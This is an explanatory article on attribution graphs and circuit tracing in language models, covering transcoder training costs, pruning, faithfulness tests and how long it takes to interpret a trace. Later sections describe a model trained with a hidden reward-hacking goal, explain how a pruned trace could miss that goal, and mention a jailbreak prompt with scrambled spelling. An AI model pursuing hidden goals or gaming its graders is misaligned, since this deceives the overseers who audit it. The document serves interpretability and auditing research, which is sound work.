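Here *a*(*s*) is the activation of *s*, and the sum runs over every layer ℓ from the layer of *s* to the last one before *t*. The decoder is what *s* writes at layer ℓ, and the encoder is what *t* reads. The matrix *J* maps what *s* writes at layer ℓ, at its own token, to what arrives at the layer and token of *t*. It adds up all the routes through the running sum and the frozen attention heads. There are too many routes to list, but multiplying the matrices layer by layer includes them all.

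The value of *t* before thresholding equals the sum of the influences *A*(*s*→*t*) over all earlier features, error nodes and prompt tokens, plus any constant term. One backward pass from *t* gives all of these influences. Researchers do this for the output and then for each active feature, so a complete graph for the example prompt would need about 23,500 backward passes.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

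Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model predicts "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. The graph below is a toy version with invented numbers and only five features.

A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 at the word "Dallas". At the last word, an attention head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.6, and what it passes on matches the encoder of a "Texas" feature with a strength of 2.5. So *w* is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, and the influence *A* is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. An error node adds 0.5, bringing the total to 5. This is above the "Texas" feature's threshold of 1, so the feature activates with a value of 5. The other influences are calculated the same way.

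| Target and its total input | Source | Influence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" (5) | "Dallas" | 4.5 | 90% |
| | error node | 0.5 | 10% |
| "say a capital" (3) | "capital" | 3 | 100% |
| "say Austin" (8) | "Texas" | 4 | 50% |
| | "say a capital" | 3 | 37.5% |
| | "Dallas" | 1 | 12.5% |
| Score of "Austin" (10) | "say Austin" | 8 | 80% |
| | "Texas" | 2 | 20% |

To rank the sources, we multiply the shares along each route from a source to the output, then add the products for each source. "Dallas" has three routes. The route through "Texas" alone contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the route through "Texas" and "say Austin" contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the route through "say Austin" alone contributes 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10, for a total of 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.30 for "capital" and 0.06 for the error node.

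In a real graph the routes are too numerous to write out, so Ameisen and colleagues put the shares in a matrix *S* and compute

*S* + *S*² + *S*³ + … = (*I* − *S*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix and each power covers the routes with that number of steps. Some influences are negative, as when one feature suppresses another. They use absolute values for the shares, so the ranking measures how much a feature matters and ignores the direction.

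If "Dallas" and "capital" get all their input from their own words, then 94% of the influence in the toy graph traces back to the prompt and 6% to the error node. The prompt's share is lower in real graphs. For a prompt about interviews with patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues report 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with ordinary ones, each with 10 million features.

The toy graph also yields a prediction that researchers could test. If they switched off "Dallas", the "Texas" feature would receive only 0.5, which is below its threshold, so it would not activate. "Say Austin" would then drop from 8 to 3, and the score of "Austin" would drop from 10 to 3. Calculating from the shares alone gives 3.6, because that calculation leaves out the threshold.

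Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *ADAG*, using questions about state capitals and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They traced neurons instead of transcoder features and used a program to sort the neurons into 64 clusters and label each one. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster associated with the names of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%, as if the model had stopped after the first step. Switching off a third cluster, which had been suppressing "Austin", raised that answer's probability slightly, to 98.4%.

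These results fit the two-step account well. But "Austin" remained the most likely answer even without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, so other parts of the model must also have carried information about the right state.

### Pruning, grouping and checking

With 23,500 active features, the example prompt would have around 140 million possible influences between features, counting only those from a feature to one in a later layer at the same or a later token. Ameisen and colleagues prune such graphs by first ranking the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeping the top nodes that together account for 80% of it. They then rank the remaining connections and keep enough to cover 98% of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and connections by a factor of 500.

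The paper describes its choice of thresholds as arbitrary, but the choice has a large effect on the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, keeping 80% left 55, and keeping 70% left 27. A score measuring how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for also fell, from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58.

The surviving nodes still include near-duplicates. In another acronym example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three different features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but on this prompt only the word's first letter matters. Ameisen and colleagues merge such features by hand into one "supernode", because none of the automatic methods they tried worked for every case. Arora and colleagues have since automated this step for neurons.

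The last stage is to check the graph in the original model. Researchers multiply the activation of a feature or supernode by some factor, insert the changed output into the model over a range of layers, and measure the effect on later features and the answer. They keep the attention weights frozen during the test. Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to the negative of its normal value. The need for such large changes suggests that their features capture only part of the mechanism.

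One of these tests used the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The first result on its own looks like strong evidence that the model handles the last digit separately, but Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact values.

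Agreement between graph and test is also weaker evidence than it seems. With frozen attention, a feature's effect on the next feature follows almost automatically from the arithmetic that produced the graph, so only the indirect effects further along are a real test. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

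Checking the pruned graph takes very little machine time. In the example model, testing each of the 55 nodes takes 55 passes, or less than a second, and testing every pair takes 1,485 passes, or 24 seconds. Testing all pairs of neurons would take as much computing as dozens of large training runs. The reduction depends on the pruning having removed the right nodes, since pairs it removed are never tested.

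### What the transcoder costs to train

Someone must first train the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues report that their Haiku transcoder trained on about 16 billion tokens, but they don't give the computing time. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator chip. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take an estimated 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 hours.

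Both figures follow from a simple rule, to within a few percent:

operations ≈ 6 × training tokens × transcoder parameters

transcoder parameters ≈ features × length of the running sum × (layers / 2 + 1)

The last factor reflects that each feature has one encoder but, on average, decoders for about half the layers. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly doubles the compute each feature needs. Deeper models probably also need more features, and more features need more training text, so total compute rises much faster than the size of the model.

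An actual run took longer than the rule suggests. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes training an ordinary transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images as well as text. The transcoders had about 5.6 million features in total, and training them took eight H100s about 60 hours, or 480 GPU-hours. At the chip speed assumed for the example model, the arithmetic alone would take about 40 GPU-hours. Small batches and time spent moving data probably explain much of the difference, and a large developer would presumably train more efficiently.

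If the example model's transcoder were the same size as Haiku's, with 30 million features and 16 billion training tokens, it would have 6.8 trillion parameters, several times more than the model itself. But 30 million features may be too few for a model with 48 million neurons. The two Gemma estimates assume about eight features per neuron and 500 to 600 training tokens per feature. At those ratios, the example model's transcoder would have about 385 million features and be trained on about 190 billion tokens.

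| Model | Features | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | published estimate |
| Gemma 2 9B, cross-layer | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | published estimate |
| Gemma 3 4B, one per layer | 5.6 million | about 0.4 billion | 480 | actual run |
| Example model, cross-layer | 30 million | 16 billion | 450,000 | extrapolation |
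| Example model, cross-layer | 385 million | 190 billion | 70 million | extrapolation |

At two dollars per GPU-hour, the smaller version for the example model would cost about $900,000 and take 19 days on 1,000 chips. The larger one would cost around $140 million and take a month on 100,000 chips. It would use about a fifth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4. Both estimates hold only if training runs at the full assumed speed.

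These are rough estimates and could be far too high. Since few features are active at once, most multiplications in training involve zeros. Ameisen and colleagues think that skipping them could cut the work by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about 30 here, although they hadn't tried it. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of features would need about a sixteenth of the computing, but they need more features to do equally well. For the same amount of computing, Ameisen and colleagues found cross-layer transcoders as good or better. The estimates are also uncertain because the model is a mixture of experts. One transcoder could imitate a layer's router and experts together, because it only has to match what the layer adds to the running sum, but imitating 384 specialised experts may take more features than imitating a dense layer of the same active size.

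Training also takes a lot of storage if researchers save the activations first, as Anthropic's team did. The inputs and outputs of all 61 feed-forward layers take up about 1.75 megabytes per token, so 16 billion tokens would fill 28 petabytes. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for Gemma Scope, a public collection of feature dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. They used more than a fifth of the computing that went into training GPT-3, or over 40,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed here. That is far more than a single transcoder needs, because the collection contains hundreds of dictionaries of different kinds and sizes. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reported that it stored about 110 petabytes of data for it and that the dictionaries have over a trillion parameters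 in total.

Most of Gemma Scope consists of sparse autoencoders, a related kind of dictionary that reconstructs a model's activations but does not imitate a layer's computation. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. In 2025, Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The attribution graphs described here need transcoders for every layer, and none of these projects provides a full set for a model known to have a trillion parameters.

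The claims for transcoders cover smaller models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports training dictionaries of 65,536 features for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens, far fewer than the billions used in the other projects. The paper also gives two ranges for one of its main results, 0.38 to 0.82 in the abstract and 52% to 82% in the introduction, so its claims about scale need independent confirmation.

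### Machine time for each prompt

Researchers can reuse a trained transcoder for any number of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for generating attribution graphs on open models, and a website run by Neuronpedia where users can explore and label the graphs. The first examples were for Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope, so their makers didn't have to pay to train new ones.

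Yang and colleagues extended this library to images. A graph for a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes on one H100, with a limit of 7,500 features. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the library to look for errors in code written by Gemma 2 2B, building a separate graph for each line. Their dataset has 7,996 labelled lines. To keep the graphs manageable, they retained at most 8,192 features and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, about a short paragraph. They say the main limitation of their approach is the computing needed for the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts because of the expense.

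Building an attribution graph takes roughly one backward pass per traced feature. More layers make each pass longer and may also add more active features. Each additional token in the prompt brings its own active features and makes every pass longer, so a prompt ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computing, and more once attention between distant tokens dominates. The total number of features in the transcoder matters less, because each has to be checked against the running sum only once and only the active ones need a backward pass.

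For the example prompt, a backward pass takes about 0.032 seconds of computing, so tracing all 23,500 features would take about 13 minutes on one chip. This is an extrapolation, and the actual run is likely to be slower. The same calculation gives about 80 seconds for the picture question, but Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes, 15 times as long. With the same overhead, the example model's graph would take about three GPU-hours, or 12 minutes on the 16 or so chips needed to hold the model. Renting the chips would cost about six dollars.

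That estimate assumes 235 active features per token, as in Haiku. Yang and colleagues allowed 48 per layer, which would be 2,928 per token in a model with 61 layers. A complete graph for 100 tokens would then contain about 290,000 features and take nearly 40 GPU-hours with the same overhead.

Tracing every active feature in a session of 100,000 tokens would take about 70 GPU-years at full speed, even with only 235 active features per token. Ameisen and colleagues describe a way to build only the most important part of the graph. The program starts at the output, finds the features with the most influence on it, runs backward passes for those, updates the ranking, and repeats until it reaches a set number of features. With a limit of 8,192 features, tracing the same session would take about 210 GPU-hours at full speed. The program treats everything it hasn't reached as unexplained, which could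 include an instruction that affected the answer through thousands of weak influences.

A graph of numbered features is of little use until someone knows what each feature responds to. To find out, Yang and colleagues ran the model on 28,000 images and about 20 million tokens of text and collected the examples that activated each feature most strongly. This took 20 GPU-hours for a graph with about 1,000 features, 60 times as long as building the graph. The example model has eight times as many active parameters, so the same procedure might take 160 GPU-hours. Text-only tools usually collect examples for all features in advance, which makes this step part of the one-time cost.

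Researchers can also avoid the one-time cost by tracing neurons directly, as Arora and colleagues do. They start with a backward pass that gives every neuron a score, its activation multiplied by the slope of the output. To make the scores more reliable than in plain attribution patching, they block the routes through queries and keys and treat each non-linear function as a fixed multiplier. They also halve the slope wherever the model multiplies two computed numbers, as it does inside each neuron, because the usual calculation would count the input twice. They then keep only neurons whose score is at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and calculate how those neurons influence one another.

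On the example prompt, scoring all 112 million neuron activations would take about 0.05 seconds of computing. If 1,000 neurons passed the threshold, calculating the influences among them would take another 32 seconds, or perhaps eight minutes with the overhead seen above. Arora and colleagues have run the method on models of up to 32 billion parameters, so these estimates are also extrapolations.

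Researchers disagree about whether neurons are good enough. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder gave clearly better results than neurons on every measure they used. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which identified Arora and colleagues' tracing method as the best one, found that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. But Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were, while the later work selected them by their estimated effect on the answer, which is a fairer way to find a small circuit. Researchers can start tracing neurons in a new trillion-parameter model as soon as they can run it, whereas a transcoder would first need weeks of training.

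## What a readable trace leaves out

An attribution graph that a person can read covers only part of the computation behind an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied Anthropic's graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, the published findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method loses some of the computation when it builds a graph, and researchers remove more to make the graph readable.

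### Errors that lead nowhere

An error node influences later features, but nothing leads into it, so a researcher tracing a route back from the answer has to stop on reaching one.

Small errors add up along a route. For the prompt about patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues report that with a cross-layer transcoder, about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features or prompt tokens, but only 61% of the influence traced all the way back to the prompt. With ordinary transcoders, the figures were 78% and 37%. The drop is probably due to the length of the routes. If 80% of the input survives each step, about 60% is left after 2.3 steps, and if 78% survives, about 40% is left after 3.7. Those are the average path lengths for a different prompt, the Copenhagen one, so the close match is partly luck. At the same rate, only about a quarter of the influence would trace back to the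 prompt in a graph with six-step routes.

The errors also tend to be worst on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past its safety training. Haiku refused, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't see what had set off the refusal. They don't find this surprising, because the transcoder had been trained on little text of that kind. But people who try to misuse a model often write strange prompts on purpose, and safety researchers would particularly want to trace those prompts.

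### Attention taken as given

Freezing the attention weights sometimes hides the only interesting step. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that an attention head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

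The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question, which doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct options. They confirmed through interventions that these features were crucial, but could only guess how the attention heads used them.

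In principle, researchers can break an attention score into parts too. The query and the key are each a sum of contributions from features at their own token, so the score has one term for every pair of features. With 235 active features per token, that is about 55,000 terms per score. The example prompt has nearly 20 million scores, one for each head and pair of tokens. A full breakdown would therefore have up to a trillion terms, compared with about 140 million possible influences in the graph without these terms.

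Tracing neurons instead of transcoder features doesn't avoid the problem, because Arora and colleagues also block the routes through queries and keys. Ameisen and colleagues described this gap in March 2025, and others have worked on it since. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for cross-layer transcoders, cites a paper called *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*.

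### What pruning removes

Pruning removes about nine tenths of a graph's nodes before anyone reads it, and some researchers never compute the less influential part. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, on the grounds that the others are "unlikely to be important" and that larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

Published diagrams are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as one that detects that the prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately don't measure whether the remaining diagram would be enough to produce the answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a study that measured something similar and found that the interpreted circuits reproduced only 0.21 of the behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the full model. Removing certain error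 nodes also severely disrupted the model, which shows that the readable part depended on parts that weren't readable.

A graph also omits every inactive feature, even if the output depended on that feature being off. Haiku has "can't answer the question" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Suppose the default input to such a feature is 3, a familiar name contributes −2.5, and the threshold is 1. The total is 0.5, so the feature stays off and is missing from the graph, although the model would have declined to answer if it had been on. Researchers can find such features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they first need to suspect that an inactive feature matters. On an average token, more than 99.999% of Haiku's 30 million features are inactive.

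### Steps the real model may not take

Even an accurate transcoder may reach its results differently from the model. On the Copenhagen prompt, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph hides this exchange because its features are merged. If the real model works that way, the shorter cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

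For the small 18-layer model, not Haiku, the uncorrected replacement model matches the original's next token 50% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the two take the same steps. The corrected version's match doesn't show this either, because it matches automatically. Ameisen and colleagues therefore disturbed the corrected version and the original in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the real change, as expected for two changes of equal size with that similarity.

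The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. With a bigger transcoder, the directions matched slightly less well, and the sizes could be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors cause the errors in size. They also froze attention in both models, so the test leaves out any differences that attention would have caused.

### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or trace reproduces what the full model does. To measure it, researchers switch off everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour is left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". The measure *m* is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, and

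faithfulness = (*m* circuit − *m* empty) / (*m* model − *m* empty)

Here "empty" means that every neuron is replaced by its average over a set of similar sentences, and "circuit" means that only the neurons outside the circuit are replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right verb as strongly as the full model does. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed. It should be close to 0, because a higher value suggests that other parts can do the same job. This checks for the backup neurons that single tests miss.

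A circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on which behaviour researchers measure. Suppose the full model gives "are" a probability of 40% and "is" 2%, while the circuit gives them 10% and 0.5%. "Are" is 20 times as likely as "is" in both cases, so the difference between their scores is the same, and the circuit has a perfect faithfulness of 1 on that measure. But the circuit gives other words 31.5 percentage points more probability than the full model does.

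Kervadec and colleagues use a measure that would detect this. They add up the differences over the whole vocabulary:

error = ½ × Σ |*P* model(token) − *P* trace(token)|

The error is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the verb example, it would be at least 0.315.

### How much of the computation matters

Kervadec and colleagues wanted to know how large a trace has to be to reproduce a model's predictions. They used ten models from seven families, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-14B, and 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words. After discarding failed runs, they had at least 4,250 passages for each model. They extracted traces of 26 sizes from each passage, from 0.001% to 80% of all connections, or about 1.3 million traces in total.

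Each connection carries a vector, whose size is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. A connection's score is its vector's size divided by the total size of all the vectors entering the same point. If three connections carry vectors of sizes 60, 30 and 10 into a point, they score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program starts at the last token in the top layer and adds the connection with the highest score. The connections that feed into it then become available, and the program keeps adding the highest-scoring available connection until the trace reaches the chosen size. The researchers then set all other connections to zero and calculate the error.

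| Share of all connections | What the trace recovers | Connections in the example model |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.01% | very little | under 1,900 |
| about 0.1% | the most likely next token | 19,400 |
| about 1% | the tokens that make up the top 40% to 60% of probability | 194,000 |
| above 1% | the rest, with slowly diminishing error | more than 194,000 |

The right-hand column applies the same percentages to the example model's 19.4 million connections, extrapolating from dense models at most a seventieth of its size. In traces containing about 0.1% of a model's connections, most of the connections are in the first half of the layers. About half belong to attention, although attention accounts for over 99% of the connections in the whole model. As traces get larger, later layers and attention make up a growing share.

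Kervadec and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the trace and keeping the rest. Predictions broke down once the trace exceeded about 0.01% of the connections, so the remaining connections couldn't make up for the loss, at least when that many were removed at once.

The size of the trace varies with the input. Kervadec and colleagues calculated a density for each passage from the area under the curve of error against trace size. A high density means that only large traces reproduce the model's prediction. Density was higher when the model was less certain of the next token, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.22 across models (range 0.04 to 0.37). It was also higher when the predicted word was rare (correlations with word frequency were between −0.45 and −0.22). Passages that were dense for one model tended to be dense for others, with an average correlation of 0.52. A small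 trace therefore works best for common words in predictable places. An agent's difficult decisions may well need larger traces, but we can't tell how much larger from Wikipedia sentences.

These results also depend on the method. The score ignores cancellation in later layers, so a better score might find smaller traces that work equally well. Setting connections to zero can produce activations that never normally occur in the model. A connection is also a coarse unit. The output of a whole feed-forward layer at one token counts as a single connection, though 18,432 active neurons produce it in the example model. A trace of 19,400 connections could therefore involve millions of neurons.

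Checking the traces took far longer than finding them. Kervadec and colleagues give these times for a model with 13 billion parameters on one Nvidia A30, a mid-range accelerator chip:

| Step | 100 passages | One passage |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the connections | 2 hours 10 minutes | 78 seconds |
| Extracting traces of 26 sizes | 50 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Checking the faithfulness of all 26 | 1 day 8 hours | 19 minutes |

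For all 5,000 passages, the checks on this one model take more than 66 days of computing, compared with about six for the other two steps. Most of the checking time comes from testing 26 sizes. A single check takes about 44 seconds, less than the scoring. For one trace of one prompt, all three steps together would take under three minutes.

Even 44 seconds is extremely slow for a pass that normally takes a fraction of a second, presumably mostly because the program handles the vector each head carries between each pair of tokens separately. If the time grows with the number and length of these vectors, a check on the example prompt would take about 10 minutes on such a chip, and checking 26 sizes would take a little over four hours. This is thousands of times as long as recording the prompt, but short compared with the months developers keep a model in service.

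### Small circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found much smaller circuits for a narrower question. It used four kinds of sentence, from simple ones like "The parents" to those with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, the researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, and the study counts a neuron separately at each token.

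Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the feed-forward layer's outputs, which combine those activations. Some earlier comparisons used the outputs and so made neurons look much worse than features from sparse autoencoders.

But 200 neurons don't fully explain the model's handling of the sentence. During the test, the attention heads worked normally and the other neurons kept their average values. Those averages came from similar sentences, so they would still contain whatever the sentences have in common, including that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore explains why the model chose "are" over "is", but not why it chose a verb.

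The connections between neurons also far outnumbered the neurons. In a separate test, the researchers started from the 1,000 most influential neurons and removed connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

The method selected 257 neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers then picked 23 by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. Because the researchers chose these 23 neurons partly for being easy to understand, they are a poor guide to what the other 234 do.

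### Can the remainder be ignored?

One reading of these results is that full tracing is unnecessary, because most of the computation has little to do with any particular answer. The verb example supports this, since its 200 neurons form only 19,900 pairs. At the example model's speed, testing every pair would take just over five minutes, and testing all 1.3 million groups of three would take about six GPU-hours. Testing just the pairs among all the neurons active on the example prompt would take about 180,000 GPU-years. If the question is why the model wrote "are" instead of "is", and the circuit has passed both the faithfulness and completeness tests, there is little reason to examine the rest.

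On the other reading, the remainder may contain what an auditor checking the model for dangerous behaviour is looking for. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that graded its answers. One flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the route from the hidden goal to this answer was weak, and ordinary cooking features contributed more. Yet when Lindsey's team pushed the hidden-goal features below zero, the answer changed to "vegetables".

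An example with invented numbers shows how a trace could miss this. Suppose "chocolate" scores 10, with 9.2 from cooking features and 0.8 from the hidden goal, and "vegetables" scores 9.5. A researcher who keeps the strongest sources until they account for 80% of the score will probably drop the hidden goal, which contributes only 8%. The graph then seems to show only ordinary reasoning about cooking, although the model would have answered "vegetables" without the hidden goal. A faithfulness test might reveal that something is missing. But if "vegetables" scored 9, the model would answer "chocolate" with or without the hidden goal. The trace would then pass a test that checks only the top answer, and the hidden goal could still decide the answer to the next question.

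Lindsey and colleagues did find the weak route, so the case also shows that graphs can reveal hidden goals, though the researchers knew what to look for. The experiment also pushed features below zero, which is a stronger change than removing them, so it doesn't prove that removal alone would have changed the answer.

Unlikely outputs raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a user's files at some step. A trace that reproduces everything else but never deletes anything has an error of only 0.01 on Kervadec and colleagues' measure, which is close to perfect. Over a million such decisions, the real agent would delete files about 10,000 times. Kervadec and colleagues chose this measure partly because unlikely tokens have little effect on it, which makes sense for studying typical predictions. An auditor would need to measure the dangerous output directly.

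Whether what a trace leaves out matters depends on the question. A small trace can explain why the model ranked one given answer above another, if someone has tested it on that choice. It's much weaker evidence that nothing else is happening in the model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method could very well miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem should only modestly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

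Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a graph would reveal such a goal 25% of the time. That rate is borrowed from the share of prompts with satisfying insight, and the real one could be quite different. If the graph shows nothing suspicious, the probability of a hidden goal falls from 10% to 7.7%. With a method that detects 95% of hidden goals, it would fall to about 0.6%. Twenty clean graphs from different prompts would bring it below 0.1% if each independently had the same 25% chance of revealing the goal. But if the goal works through attention, for example, all twenty graphs could fail to show it for the same reason.

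## The work of explaining a finished trace

Once a computer has built an attribution graph, a person still has to work out what it means. When Anthropic published its method in March 2025, it estimated that this takes a few hours per graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. Those times apply when the method works, which it did for about a quarter of their prompts.

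### Where the hours go

The analyst starts by reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly and naming the feature from them. At a minute per feature, a pruned graph of 55 features takes nearly an hour. The name also has to fit the prompt. In the Dallas graph, one feature responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only the "Texas" part matters for finding the capital.

The analyst then groups features with similar roles and sets aside the necessary but dull ones. The remaining groups should suggest a hypothesis. For example, after Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. This suggested that the model planned its rhymes, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the last word of a line only on reaching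 it. To test the hypothesis, they suppressed those features, added one for "green" and measured the effect on the final word. They tried the same change at other tokens, but it worked only at the line break.

Each such test takes seconds of computing, but someone has to think of it and interpret the result. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before testing so that the results couldn't influence those choices. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so an explanation of one poem may not apply to another.

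### From one token to a whole answer

A graph explains the prediction of one token, and a 1,000-token answer contains 1,000 predictions. In the table below, "a few hours" means three hours and a working year is 1,800 hours.

| What the analyst explains | Predictions | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token of a 1,000-token answer | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.7 |
| One token per 20-token sentence of that answer | 50 | 150 | 0.08 |
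| A 100,000-token session, if the agent wrote a tenth of it | 10,000 | 30,000 | 17 |
| The same session, if the agent wrote all of it | 100,000 | 300,000 | 167 |

Multiplying three hours by the number of tokens overstates the work in some ways. Some tokens take less time to explain, such as "mento" once the model has written "Sacra". Neighbouring predictions also share many features, which the analyst has to name only once. Several people can divide the work, so 100 trained analysts, if that many exist, could explain the 1,000-token answer in about a week.

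Anthropic's three-hour estimate also understates the work in other ways. It came from short prompts, whereas a model late in a long session draws on far more text, which makes the graph larger. The three hours also cover only one attempt, and with one success in four, each satisfying explanation takes 12 hours on average. More time may not help with the predictions where the attempt fails. The analyst also has to connect separate graphs. Suppose an agent writes down a plan at token 5,000 and acts on it at token 60,000. The later graph can at best show that the model used the plan, so the analyst has to go back to earlier graphs to find out why the model made it.

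One way to save time is to trace only the tokens that matter. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that write out their reasoning. Its program first discards the tokens the model was most certain of. To select from the rest, it replaces each token in turn, has the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. It then traces each sentence from the last selected token and ignores features at unselected tokens.

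Shen and colleagues use these graphs to score whether the written reasoning matches the computation, which is easier than explaining the computation to a person. Their filter would also be risky for an auditor. If an agent gives a high probability to a command that deletes a file, the filter might discard the token that needs explaining.

### How ADAG writes its explanations

Arora and colleagues automated the reading itself with ADAG, the program from April 2026 that sorted neurons into 64 clusters for the Dallas question. It begins by calculating an attribution profile for every neuron in the graph, which consists of two lists:

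input attribution from token *i* = *x*ᵢ · ∂*m*/∂*x*ᵢ

output contribution to answer *j* = *m* × ∂(score of *j*)/∂*m*

Here *m* is the neuron's activation and *x*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token *i*. The first list shows which words in the prompt activated the neuron, and the second shows which answers the neuron raised or lowered. Analysts more often look at the text immediately around the token where a neuron fires. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora's team found that the eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers.

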